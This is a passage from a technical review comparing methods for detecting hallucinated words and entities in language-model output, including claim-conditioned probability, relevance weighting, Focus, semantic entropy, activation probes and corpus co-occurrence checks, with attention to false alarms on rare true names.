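The negative logarithm of CCP measures uncertainty in nats, like surprisal. In the earlier example about Nabokov's birthplace, "St." and "Saint" had a combined probability of 0.45, Moscow had 0.05, and years had 0.50. CCP excludes the years, so it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. Its negative logarithm is 0.11 nats, which is the part of the original 1.49 nats that came from doubt about the city.

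A list of films is harder. In the first example, the model gave *Goodfellas* a probability of 0.50, *Casino* 0.30, *Joker* 0.10, and *Heat* and *Ronin* 0.05 each. The score for *Heat* depends on how the entailment model labels the other four titles:

| Labels for the other titles | CCP for *Heat* | Uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All neutral | 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 | 0 |
| *Goodfellas* contradictory, the rest neutral | 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.09 | 2.40 |
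| All contradictory | 0.05 / 1.00 = 0.05 | 3.00 |

Neutral is the right label, since the titles don't exclude each other. If the entailment model labels all four contradictory, CCP gives the same 3.00 nats as surprisal. With a threshold of 2.0 nats, mislabeling only *Goodfellas* brings the false alarm back. Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that entailment models were built for a slightly different purpose and need closer study, but they don't report how often theirs mislabels titles in a list.

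Even when the labels are correct, CCP can miss errors. If the model had written *Serpico*, which De Niro isn't in, the true titles would again be neutral and the uncertainty would again be 0, so CCP would not flag the false title. CCP works better for facts with a single value, such as a year of birth.

Fadeeva and colleagues score a whole claim by multiplying the CCP values of its words and subtracting the product from 1. They set CCP to 1 for function words, so these add no uncertainty. On English biographies, the AUROC was 0.66 for Mistral 7b and Vicuna 13b, 0.71 for Jais 13b and 0.58 for GPT-3.5. The plain product of token probabilities scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower. CCP also came first in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, though it led by only 0.01 on GPT-4's Arabic biographies. The entailment model added 3% to 8% to the running time, depending on its size.

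### Giving important words more weight

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* that some words carry more of an answer's meaning than others. A model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume might answer "density of an object". Only "density" is needed to answer the question, but in their example "of" has very high uncertainty.

Their method, SAR, measures a token's relevance by deleting it. A second model rates how similar the shortened answer is to the full one, and the relevance $R_t$ is 1 minus that similarity. The program divides each relevance by the sum for the whole answer and uses the results as weights for the surprisals $s_t$:

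$$\text{TokenSAR} = \sum_t \frac{R_t}{\sum_j R_j} \, s_t$$

Suppose the four words have surprisals of 0.5, 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1 nats and relevances of 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.16. The ordinary mean is 0.95 nats, mostly because the word "of" has a surprisal of 3.0. Weighting by relevance lowers the mean to 0.48 nats.

Duan and colleagues found that low-relevance tokens accounted for most of the total uncertainty in answers from OPT-13b, an open model. But most tokens had low relevance, and the researchers added up the uncertainty at each level of relevance instead of averaging it, so the result doesn't show that a low-relevance token is typically more uncertain than a high-relevance one.

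The weights helped only a little in the original tests on short questions. Across four chat models and two datasets, TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for summed surprisal and 0.644 for surprisal divided by length. Most of the improvement came from a separate part of the method, which samples several answers and lowers the uncertainty of those that resemble the others. That part had an average AUROC of 0.727 on its own.

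SAR's weights can reduce the influence of prepositions, but they do little to distinguish a correct name from a wrong one. Deleting *Heat* or *Serpico* leaves the same sentence, so the true and the false title should have similar relevance.

### Scoring only the keywords

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, combined several corrections. Their method, Focus, uses spaCy to find named entities of 18 types and other nouns. It ignores all other words. The base score of a keyword is

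$$h_t = -\ln p(x_t) + 2^{H_t}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy in bits. Both papers describe this as a sum of surprisal and entropy, but the second term is an exponential of entropy. It equals the number of options when all are equally likely. If eight film titles are equally likely and all true, each scores 2.08 + 8, or about 10.1. With twenty titles, each scores about 23. The base score therefore penalises a choice between true names even more heavily than surprisal does.

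Focus then passes uncertainty from earlier keywords to later ones. It uses the model's *attention weights*, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation at the current one:

$$\hat{h}_t = h_t + \gamma \sum_{j<t} w_{tj} \, \hat{h}_j$$

The weight $w_{tj}$ is the share of attention that goes to the earlier keyword $j$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The added uncertainty is meant to catch false statements that a model makes confidently because they follow from an earlier mistake. In one biography, GPT-3 wrote that C. V. Ananda Bose belonged to India's delegation to the United Nations in 1951, then repeated the sentence with the year 1952. The repetition had a base score of only 1.36, and the added uncertainty raised it to 53.5. A true name that follows several uncertain ones gets the same kind of penalty. If every keyword had the same base score, the totals would climb towards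 ten times that score as the text went on.

Two further corrections change the probabilities themselves. The first inserts the type of each named entity before it. After "Caquatto was born in", the model's most probable continuation was "West", the start of a town's name, which left less probability for the year 1992. With a marker for a date in front, the three leading candidates were all date-related and "West" fell to 0.03. Ideally, this divides the probability of the written word by the total for all suitable candidates $c$:

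$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in c} p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

As in CCP, a year no longer counts as an alternative to a place, but film titles still count as alternatives to each other because they all have the same type. The correction also depends on spaCy, which in one case tagged the television drama *The Great Ambition* as an organisation.

The other change multiplies each candidate's probability by its *inverse document frequency*, a number that is larger for words found in fewer documents, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two candidates each have a probability of 0.5 and one has twice the inverse document frequency, that one ends up at 0.67 and the other at 0.33. This raises the probability of rare names whether or not they are correct.

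Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested Focus on the 1,908 GPT-3 sentences from SelfCheckGPT. Here are the AUPRCs with LLaMA-30b as the scoring model, adding one correction at a time:

| Version | Finding non-factual sentences | Finding factual sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Base score, all words | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Keywords only | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| With uncertainty from earlier keywords | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| With entity types | 0.89 | 0.65 |
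| With word frequency | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The full version beat GPT-3's own average surprisal, which scored 0.83 and 0.54. Manakul and colleagues had found that substitute models performed noticeably worse than the original, so a well-chosen score can evidently make up for using another model's probabilities.

Selecting keywords alone had almost no effect in this test, where nearly every sentence contains keywords. Using entity types had a much larger effect, lowering the average base score from 5.6 to 2.8 for accurate sentences and from 15.0 to 4.1 for seriously inaccurate ones. This removed much of the irrelevant doubt from accurate sentences, but it also narrowed the gap between the two averages.

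### The three corrections on the same biographies

The results for Llama3-8B on HalluEntity are below. As before, precision, recall and F1 are measured at the threshold that gives the best F1, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the other figures.

| | CCP | SAR | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| AUPRC | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
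| Recall | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| False-positive rate (derived) | 100% | about 25% | about 19% |

In an average biography with 18 wrong units, SAR catches 9 of them and raises about 26 false alarms. Focus catches 12 and raises about 19, while surprisal catches 13 but raises 61. Focus also had the highest AUROC on all 17 models, between 0.74 and 0.79.

CCP's highest scores do contain information, since its AUPRC of 0.25 is well above the base rate of 0.15 and the 0.17 for surprisal. Even so, its best threshold by F1 flags every unit for all models except phi-2. On phi-2, CCP had a precision of 0.26 and a recall of 0.27, which implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. The F1 was 0.266, barely better than the 0.261 for flagging everything. The other models may have had a similar threshold with an F1 just below that of flagging everything.

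Below that threshold, the scores apparently contain almost no information. If CCP gave all the remaining units the same score, phi-2's recall and false-positive rate would imply an AUROC of 0.57, which is what Yeh and colleagues report. Such ties occur whenever no candidate contradicts the written word, because the formula then gives true and false names alike an uncertainty of 0. Yeh and colleagues don't report how many scores were tied, so this explanation is untested.

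SAR had the lowest false-positive rate and the highest miss rate for most types of word, and it missed named entities in particular. In one biography, it gave a low score to the second mention of "Santa Cruz". Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the sentence because the other half of the name remains, so both tokens get a low weight even though the name is informative. SAR raises fewer false alarms on names partly because it gives some names little weight.

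This use also differs from SAR's original one, in which the weights determine how much each token contributes to the score of a complete answer. On HalluEntity, the weights directly determine which words get flagged, so other words can't compensate when a wrong name has a low weight.

Focus has the opposite problem with names. Its filter removes many of surprisal's false alarms by giving function words a score of 0. But it separates true keywords from false ones with a base score that is high wherever many names are possible, which explains the many false alarms on names described earlier.

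Focus has an overall false-positive rate of 19%, but its rate on names could be far higher. About 35% of the correct words in the biographies are keywords, meaning common nouns, proper nouns or numbers. If keywords make up a similar share of the correct text units and account for all the false alarms, Focus flags roughly half of the correct keywords.

The version that Yeh and colleagues describe also omits the original step of inserting entity types, though it does adjust for word frequency. Inserting the types had brought the largest gain in finding factual sentences. Restoring that step might reduce false alarms where either a date or a place could come next, but it shouldn't help with a list of films.

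For comparison, *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into small facts and checks each against a supplied document. It scored an AUROC of 0.80 and an AUPRC of 0.55 on HalluEntity. Focus comes close on AUROC without using a document, but its AUPRC is only 0.40. The larger gap on AUPRC suggests that Focus is better at dismissing the many easy correct units than at picking out the wrong ones.

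### Why did CCP do better in its original tests?

CCP ranked first in the tests by Fadeeva and colleagues but last or nearly last on HalluEntity. The AUROCs conflict less than these rankings. CCP scored 0.58 on GPT-3.5's biographies in the original study and 0.57 on the HalluEntity biographies, which also came from an early version of ChatGPT. CCP was weak on both sets, although they cover different people and use different units.

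The highest figure in the original study, 0.78, comes from 100 claims by Vicuna 13b that two annotators checked by hand. About 30 of these claims were unsupported, so the standard error is around 0.05. FActScore's automatic labels gave 0.74 on the same 100 claims and 0.66 on all 3,617 Vicuna claims. Human labels seem to have added about 0.04, and the rest of the difference between 0.66 and 0.78 comes from which claims were in the sample.

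The original results also look less impressive when measured by AUPRC. For Vicuna, AUPRC was 0.24, just above the base rate of 22% unsupported claims. The 0.25 on HalluEntity is further above its base rate of 15%.

The studies also applied CCP differently. Fadeeva and colleagues measured the effect of several choices on Vicuna's biographies, where the standard version had an AUROC of 0.66:

| | Original version | HalluEntity version | AUROC after a similar change |
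|---|---|---|---|
| Text scored | The model's own | GPT-3.5's, scored by other models | not tested |
| Unit | Claim | Text unit | not tested |
| Combining words or tokens | Product | Mean | 0.65 |
| Function words | CCP set to 1 | No special rule given | 0.63 |
| Earlier words shown to the entailment model | Those in the same claim | The preceding text | 0.59 |
| Entailment model | DeBERTa-large | DeBERTa-base | 0.65 |

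The earlier words matter most, while the product and the size of the entailment model hardly matter. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave the entailment model the whole sentence up to the word being checked, it gave too much weight to the shared text and labelled many alternatives as having the same meaning. Yeh and colleagues also put the preceding text before each alternative. Too many "same meaning" labels would push CCP towards 1 almost everywhere and produce the ties that the HalluEntity results suggest. This is the most plausible single explanation, but the ablation used claims, and nobody has reported the same comparison on HalluEntity's text units.

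The rule for function words probably matters more on HalluEntity than it did in the original tests. In those tests, a preposition was only one factor in a claim's score. In HalluEntity, many prepositions are separate units and nearly always count as correct, so setting their uncertainty to 0 would remove false alarms on them but wouldn't change the scores of names.

Scoring another model's text is another possibility. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it biases the evaluation because the scoring model might have written something else. CCP may be especially vulnerable because its formula leaves out a name's own probability when the name isn't among the scoring model's ten most probable candidates. This can happen when Llama3-8B scores a name written by GPT-3.5, but not when a model scores its own text and always writes its most probable word. The correlations between models that Yeh and colleagues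 report cover surprisal and entropy, so they don't show whether CCP is affected.

The choice of unit changes what counts as an error. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, labels claims because labels for single tokens can be arbitrary. If a price of "$1,699" is wrong, it's unclear whether the dollar sign and comma are wrong too, since both could appear in the correct price. HalluEntity reduces this problem by grouping tokens into units, but many of those units are single function words, unlike claims, which always contain something to check.

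Rankings also change in studies that use one implementation throughout. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including CCP, TokenSAR and semantic entropy, on four tasks with three models. The link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and the ranking of the scores varied substantially with the task and the model. The scores were for whole responses, so the results don't show which method is best for names, but they make it less surprising that CCP can lead in one study and trail in another.

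### Comparing several answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, doesn't try to repair the probability of each word. An entailment model groups the answers, placing two together if each entails the other. In the simplest version, the probability of a group $C_i$ is its share of the answers, and the score is the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p(C_i) \ln p(C_i)$$

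Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, use a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a play by Shakespeare. Suppose that, in ten samples, a model answers "Shylock" five times, "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" three times and "Jessica" twice. The entropy over the three strings is 1.03 nats. Grouping the two versions of the correct answer lowers it to 0.50 nats because their difference in wording no longer counts as uncertainty.

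Semantic entropy still puts different true answers in different groups, which is why the score got worse on the earlier questions with several valid answers. It is also 0 whenever every sample has the same meaning, even if the answer is false. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found this for 39% of the hallucinated cases on AmbigQA and 99% of those on a set of financial summaries. Among answers with zero semantic entropy, the median token-based uncertainty was still higher for hallucinated answers than for the others on six of seven datasets. Token probabilities can therefore contain information that disagreement between samples misses, although neither helps if the model repeats a false name with high confidence.

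Yeh and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their comparison because it doesn't assign a score to each token. However, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* localises it by sampling several completions from the same point in a text and grouping them. This requires many extra generations for a long biography, and the completions of "He appeared in" would contain different titles that are all correct.

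The amount of disagreement also depends on the sampling *temperature*, a number $\tau$ that makes the distribution flatter or sharper before the program draws a token. Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 2 changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. Lamb and colleagues found that choosing one temperature on separate data improved semantic entropy on question answering. But changing the temperature never reverses the order of two candidates at the same position, so a false title that is more probable than a true one remains so at every temperature.

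### When do two answers state the same fact?

Semantic entropy, CCP and SAR all depend on a second model's judgement of meaning. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (September 2026) that this judgement is the main weakness of methods that compare sampled answers. They say the comparison should check whether two answers give the same fact in response to the question, which they call *factual equivalence*.

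Researchers tested existing tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. In one set, both answers were correct but had very different lengths, as in "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave these pairs a mean similarity of 0.29, because a short answer may not entail every detail of a long one. In another set, the answers were identical except for the key fact. A sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, gave these pairs a similarity of 0.91.

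The second result may help explain SAR's trouble with names. SAR measures the effect of deleting a token, while these pairs replace a fact, but both depend on a similarity model being sensitive to small, important changes. If replacing one city with another lowers the similarity only from 1 to 0.91, deleting half of a city's name may hardly lower it.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder specifically for this comparison. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had another model mark them as correct or incorrect, and built triplets from two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. If $\phi_a$ and $\phi_+$ are the encodings of the correct answers and $\phi_-$ that of the incorrect one, the training minimises

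$$\max\left(0,\; \langle \phi_a, \phi_- \rangle - \langle \phi_a, \phi_+ \rangle + 0.2\right)$$

The angle brackets stand for similarity. The loss is 0 once the correct pair is more similar than the mixed pair by at least 0.2.

The new encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of which involved questions about images. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.58 to 0.84. The comparison also became about 30 times faster, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of processing every pair. The original semantic entropy had done worse than average token entropy, which scored 0.640, so a poor comparison of meanings can outweigh the benefit of the extra samples.

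The training assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. This holds for the capital of France but not for "Name a film with Robert De Niro", where *Heat* and *Casino* are both correct but state different facts. The false alarm would remain if the encoder kept these answers apart. It would disappear if the encoder learned to group them because both are correct, but the groupings would then depend on truth as well as equivalence. The average results don't show which happens on such questions.

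### Newer ways to choose the tokens

The same encoder also yields weights for a single answer. It represents each token by a vector, and Hoche and colleagues treat the vector's length as the token's importance. If $\lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert$ is that length, the score is a weighted average of the token entropies:

$$U = \sum_t \frac{\lVert \mathbf{v}_t \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{v}_j \rVert} \, H_t$$

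This method uses the same idea as SAR, but the weights come from a model trained to identify which words change the answer. The average AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678. It rose from 0.67 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.74 to 0.70 on HotpotQA.

In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) weight each token in an answer about an image by how much it depends on that image. One of their measures compares the next-token distribution with and without the image. The method often improved on existing token scores, but it has no direct equivalent for a biography written from memory.

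A simpler option is the first-token score described earlier. *The First Token Knows* compared it with agreement among ten sampled answers on TriviaQA and PopQA, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first-token score did as well or slightly better with a single generation, and combining the two signals added little. On short factual questions, the first token's distribution therefore already reflects much of the disagreement between samples. The paper lists long texts and confident falsehoods as limits of the method. The score also still raises the false alarms on true film titles that CCP was designed to remove.

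## Can other signals separate a rare true name from an invented one?

A model computes its output probabilities by passing each token through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations* or a *hidden state*. These numbers may contain information about an error that is missing from the final probabilities.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found such a loss when ten open models faced questions without a definite answer or with missing context. The researchers compared each model's scores for the best opening of a real answer and of a reply such as "I don't know", then traced the difference to individual parts of the model. Parts in earlier layers favoured answering, while those in later layers favoured abstaining, but often too weakly to change the outcome. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable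 questions. A small classifier that read these parts separately chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own final scores did, and declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often.

### A probe for invented entities

A classifier of this kind is called a *probe*. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, the researchers trained probes to recognise individual invented names, dates and citations. They asked five open models for detailed answers on many subjects, including famous people, court cases and scientific references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

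The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of a token's activations and converts it to a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest value among its tokens.

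Labels can cover more text than the error itself. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Training therefore starts with every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. A false entity then needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a true entity must score low. A stronger version of the probe also trains *LoRA adapters*, which are small additions to the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training keeps the change small.

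The table shows results on long answers to LongFact, a set of fact-seeking questions. "Errors caught" is the share of incorrect entities each detector flags when it also flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | Errors caught | Llama-3.3-70B: AUROC | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 36% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
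| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

This comparison is more informative about names than the one on HalluEntity, because it scores only entities. Suppose 15 of the 100 entities in an answer are wrong. A probe with 70% recall catches 10 or 11 of these errors and raises 8 or 9 false alarms. Entropy catches only 4 or 5 with the same number of false alarms.

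The probes' advantage is smaller on short answers. On TriviaQA, entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 for the 8B model, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in different models. Its probes far outperformed output-based scores on questions that invited common misconceptions, but only matched those scores on ordinary questions. Probes trained on a single dataset also did poorly on others, with AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66, but training on several datasets together improved them.

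### Do the probes detect falsehood or obscurity?

The entity-probe study checked its labels by paraphrasing Wikipedia passages and inserting 904 errors. Its labelling pipeline caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. In a separate check of 50 entities from the models' answers, a person doing independent web searches agreed with 84% of the labels.

Labels with this many mistakes limit the score that even a perfect detector could get. Let $A$ be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right and $B$ the share of "supported" labels that are right. If the mistakes are random, a detector that ranks every false entity above every true one has a measured AUROC of

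$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{A + B}{2}$$

With the error rates from the Wikipedia test, even a probe that perfectly separated true entities from false ones would score at most about 0.82 against the labels, whatever share of the entities is false. The probes with adapters scored 0.89 and 0.90, so either the labels on the models' own answers were more accurate than those in the Wikipedia test, or the probes had learned to predict some of the labelling mistakes.

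The first explanation is plausible, since an inserted error may be harder to find than one a model makes naturally. But the second would matter a lot for rare names, because a true name that the search can't confirm counts as hallucinated, as with the HalluEntity labels, and a probe that flags it is scored as correct. The published false-positive rate isn't broken down by rarity, so an average of 10% could hide a much higher rate on obscure names.

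Another result suggests that correct but difficult facts cause false alarms. When the researchers ran each probe on text from other models, every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that larger models produce true content that the smaller model behind the probe lacks the knowledge to verify.

The other result comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered fewer than 30% of the questions it attempted. The researchers stopped an answer whenever a token's probe score rose above a threshold. The remaining answers were more reliable, but lowering the hallucination rate meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

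Some internal signals respond to names in general. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) switched off a block of a model's middle layers and measured how far each token's log-probability fell. The drop was large for entities and numbers and near zero for function words. Hallucinated tokens had unusually large drops more often than other tokens did. But those other tokens apparently included function words, so part of the difference may exist only because errors tend to fall on names.

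The team also built a decoding method that penalises tokens with very large drops. On biographies, it raised the factuality score of Llama-3.1-8B from 47 to 67, but those of Mistral and Qwen models by less than one point. The method's effect on correct names is unknown.

### Real entities in a false relation

An entity probe is meant to detect invented entities, but many errors connect real entities incorrectly. In "De Niro appeared in *Serpico*", both the actor and the film exist, but he did not appear in it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes this as the main conceptual limit of its method.

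In practice the boundary is less strict. When the labelling model couldn't attach an error to one entity, it sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "at his residence in San Diego" in a legal text. The training data therefore included some false relations, and the probes sometimes flagged such phrases too. But the results don't give separate recall for invented entities and false relations, so the 70% may not apply to errors like *Serpico*.

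### Features for known and unknown names

A more direct approach is to look for a signal that the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for one with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities from the Wikidata database. They counted an entity as "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest.

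For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A score of 1 means the feature is active on every unknown name and on no known one. The best features were in the middle layers and worked across all four entity types. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered title "20 Angry Men".

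These features affect whether a model answers. Artificially increasing the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the "known" feature lowered refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

A "known" signal could prevent some of the false alarms on film titles. If a model recognises *Heat*, the signal should be active no matter how many other films could have come next. Nobody appears to have tested this on lists of titles.

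But the signal can't separate rare true names from invented ones, because both can be unknown to the model. The unknown entities from Wikidata were real, and the "unknown" features were also more active on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. One published example is a sentence about someone born in "Anthon", a small town in Iowa. A detector that treated this feature as a sign of falsehood would flag the town. It would also miss *Serpico*, which a model is likely to recognise.

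### SpanUQ predicts disagreement

SpanUQ, the method by Zhang and colleagues, also uses a probe that takes activations as input. The probe is trained to predict how often 20 other answers from the same model would contradict a claim, without generating those answers, rather than whether the claim is true. It averages the activations from three layers in the middle and later parts of the model, then uses 32 learned "queries" to search the text for claims. For each claim, it predicts the start and end positions and an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The probe has about 25 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the size of Qwen3-14B, the main model tested.

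For that model, SpanUQ had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.60 for token entropy and 0.81 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares ten sampled answers. In biographies, its AUROC was nearly as high for tail entities (0.937) as for head entities (0.953). The test set was balanced by uncertainty, so it lacked the large gap between the two groups found in the training data. Every tail biography was about an obscure person, so the probe must have distinguished between claims within that group, not just recognised obscure people.

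These AUROCs measure how well the probe predicts disagreement. If most of the other answers contradict a correct birthplace, flagging it counts as a correct prediction, even though it is a false alarm about a true name.

Annotators checked 2,000 claims. The consistency labels marked 291 of them as uncertain, of which about 226 were wrong and 65 correct. Of the other 1,709 claims, about 147 (8.6%) were wrong. A probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore catch 61% of the errors and flag 4% of the correct claims. The errors it missed would mostly be falsehoods that the model repeated consistently.

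SpanUQ itself still did better than entropy against the human judgements. When the researchers discarded the fifth of the claims with the highest predicted uncertainty, the error rate among the rest fell from 18.6% to 10.5%. These figures allow a comparison at the same number of flags:

| Method, flagging 20% of claims | Flags that are wrong claims | Errors caught | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
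| SpanUQ | 51% | 55% | 12% |
| Token entropy | 32% | 35% | 17% |

This is good evidence that SpanUQ reduces false alarms overall, and the evidence doesn't depend on the training labels. Part of the gain probably comes from labels that ignore competition between true statements. It is less certain that SpanUQ reduces false alarms for rare names, because the human judgements aren't divided into common and rare entities.

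Zhang and colleagues also describe a biography in which the probe correctly gave low uncertainty to an actor's appearance in *The Manchurian Candidate*, but gave an uncertainty of 0.85 to the role the actor played. None of the sampled answers that addressed the role contradicted it. The probe had apparently detected uncertainty, not visible in the samples, about whether the actor played that role.

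### Counting names in the training text

Activations show what a model has learned, but one can also look at the text it learned from. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses that text to decide when a model should look up outside documents and add them to its input, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Because each search takes time and may return irrelevant text, many systems search only when the model seems uncertain, often judging this from token probabilities.

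QuCo-RAG instead uses counts from the roughly 4 trillion tokens on which the open OLMo-2 models were trained. Before the model answers, the program counts how often each entity in the question appears there. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves documents. After each sentence, a small language model extracts facts in the form of a first entity $h$, a relation and a second entity $t$. The program then counts the passages $\omega$, each 1,000 tokens long, that contain both entities:

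$$\text{cooc}(h, t) = |\{\omega : h \in \omega \text{ and } t \in \omega\}|$$

If any pair has a count of zero, the program retrieves documents and the model rewrites the sentence.

One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title was rare, so QuCo-RAG retrieved documents first, and the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski. The model then called his mother "Anna Żuławski". His name and hers never appeared together in the corpus, so QuCo-RAG searched again, which led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. Given the same question, a system based on entropy and attention accepted an invented director with high confidence and then searched for that director's mother.

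The figures below are the percentages of exactly correct answers OLMo-2-7B gave to 1,000 multi-step questions, grouped by the average number of times each question's entities appear in the corpus.

| Average entity count | Questions | No retrieval | One search for every question | QuCo-RAG | Gain over no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 22.8 | 10.0 |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1 | 20.5 | 28.2 | 17.1 |
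| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 13.5 |
| 1,000–5,000 | 141 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 17.7 |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 42.6 | 16.7 |

QuCo-RAG gained 10 to 17 points for the rarest entities, while two systems that relied on the model's own uncertainty gained less than 3 points or lost accuracy. But its gains were just as large for the most common entities, so they don't show a special benefit for rare names. The gains also depend on both how accurate the warnings were and how useful the documents were. Compared with a single search for every question, QuCo-RAG gained 8.9 and 7.7 points in the two rarest groups, but it searched more than twice per question.

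The check on pairs contributed more than the check on rare names. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for removing the check on rare names. This agrees with Ni and colleagues' finding that a director's own popularity made almost no difference once the strength of the pairing was held constant.

### A true pair that never appears together

Counting how often two names appear together in text can separate a rare true name from an invented one if someone has documented the true one. Suppose a local newspaper once reported that a minor basketball player was born in Anthon. The player and Anthon then appear together at least once, while the player and an invented town would normally never appear together. A language model that saw the article only once might still give both towns similar probabilities.

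A true pair can also have a count of zero. The search matches exact strings, so a text containing "NYC" doesn't match a claim about "New York City". It can also miss passages that use only a surname or omit the accents in "Żuławski". The fact may be newer than the corpus, or the model may have inferred it correctly from two separate documents. If the program uses OLMo-2's corpus to check another model, that model may have learned the fact from a text outside that corpus.

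Exact matching may considerably undercount entities. The average entity count was zero for 180 of the 1,000 questions, although the questions were built from Wikipedia, which training corpora usually include. Many of these entities probably appear in the corpus in a slightly different form.

Min and colleagues accept such false alarms because an unnecessary search does little harm compared with an undetected error. That is reasonable for a system that searches and then rewrites, since the documents may confirm the name, but less reasonable for a tool that highlights suspicious words, because the reader would see a warning on a true fact. Even in QuCo-RAG, a search that finds nothing useful could lead the model to replace a true name with a false one. The paper doesn't report how often true pairs trigger a search.

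Its analysis of missed errors used 200 wrong answers from each of two datasets, with another model marking the false sentences. The pair check caught 52% of those sentences in one dataset and 47% in the other. Between 59% and 68% of the missed sentences contained a false relation between entities that do appear together, the same kind of error as placing De Niro in *Serpico*.

An optional check looks for the exact phrase formed by the two entities and their relation. It raised detection to between 77% and 81% and improved accuracy by about 2 points, but it increased searches by 39% to 51%. A true fact can easily be worded another way, so many of the extra searches were probably false alarms.

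### What each method needs

| | Model access | Labelled data | Searchable corpus | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity probe | Activations | Entities checked by web search; 2,000 answers were enough for each of three models | Only the web, for labelling | Almost no extra time per answer |
| Known-entity features | Activations and a sparse autoencoder for the model | Entities sorted into known and unknown | None | Low once the autoencoder exists |
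| SpanUQ | Activations | 20 extra answers to each of 20,000 prompts, compared by another language model | None | 3 to 9 GPU-hours to train; under 3% extra time per answer |
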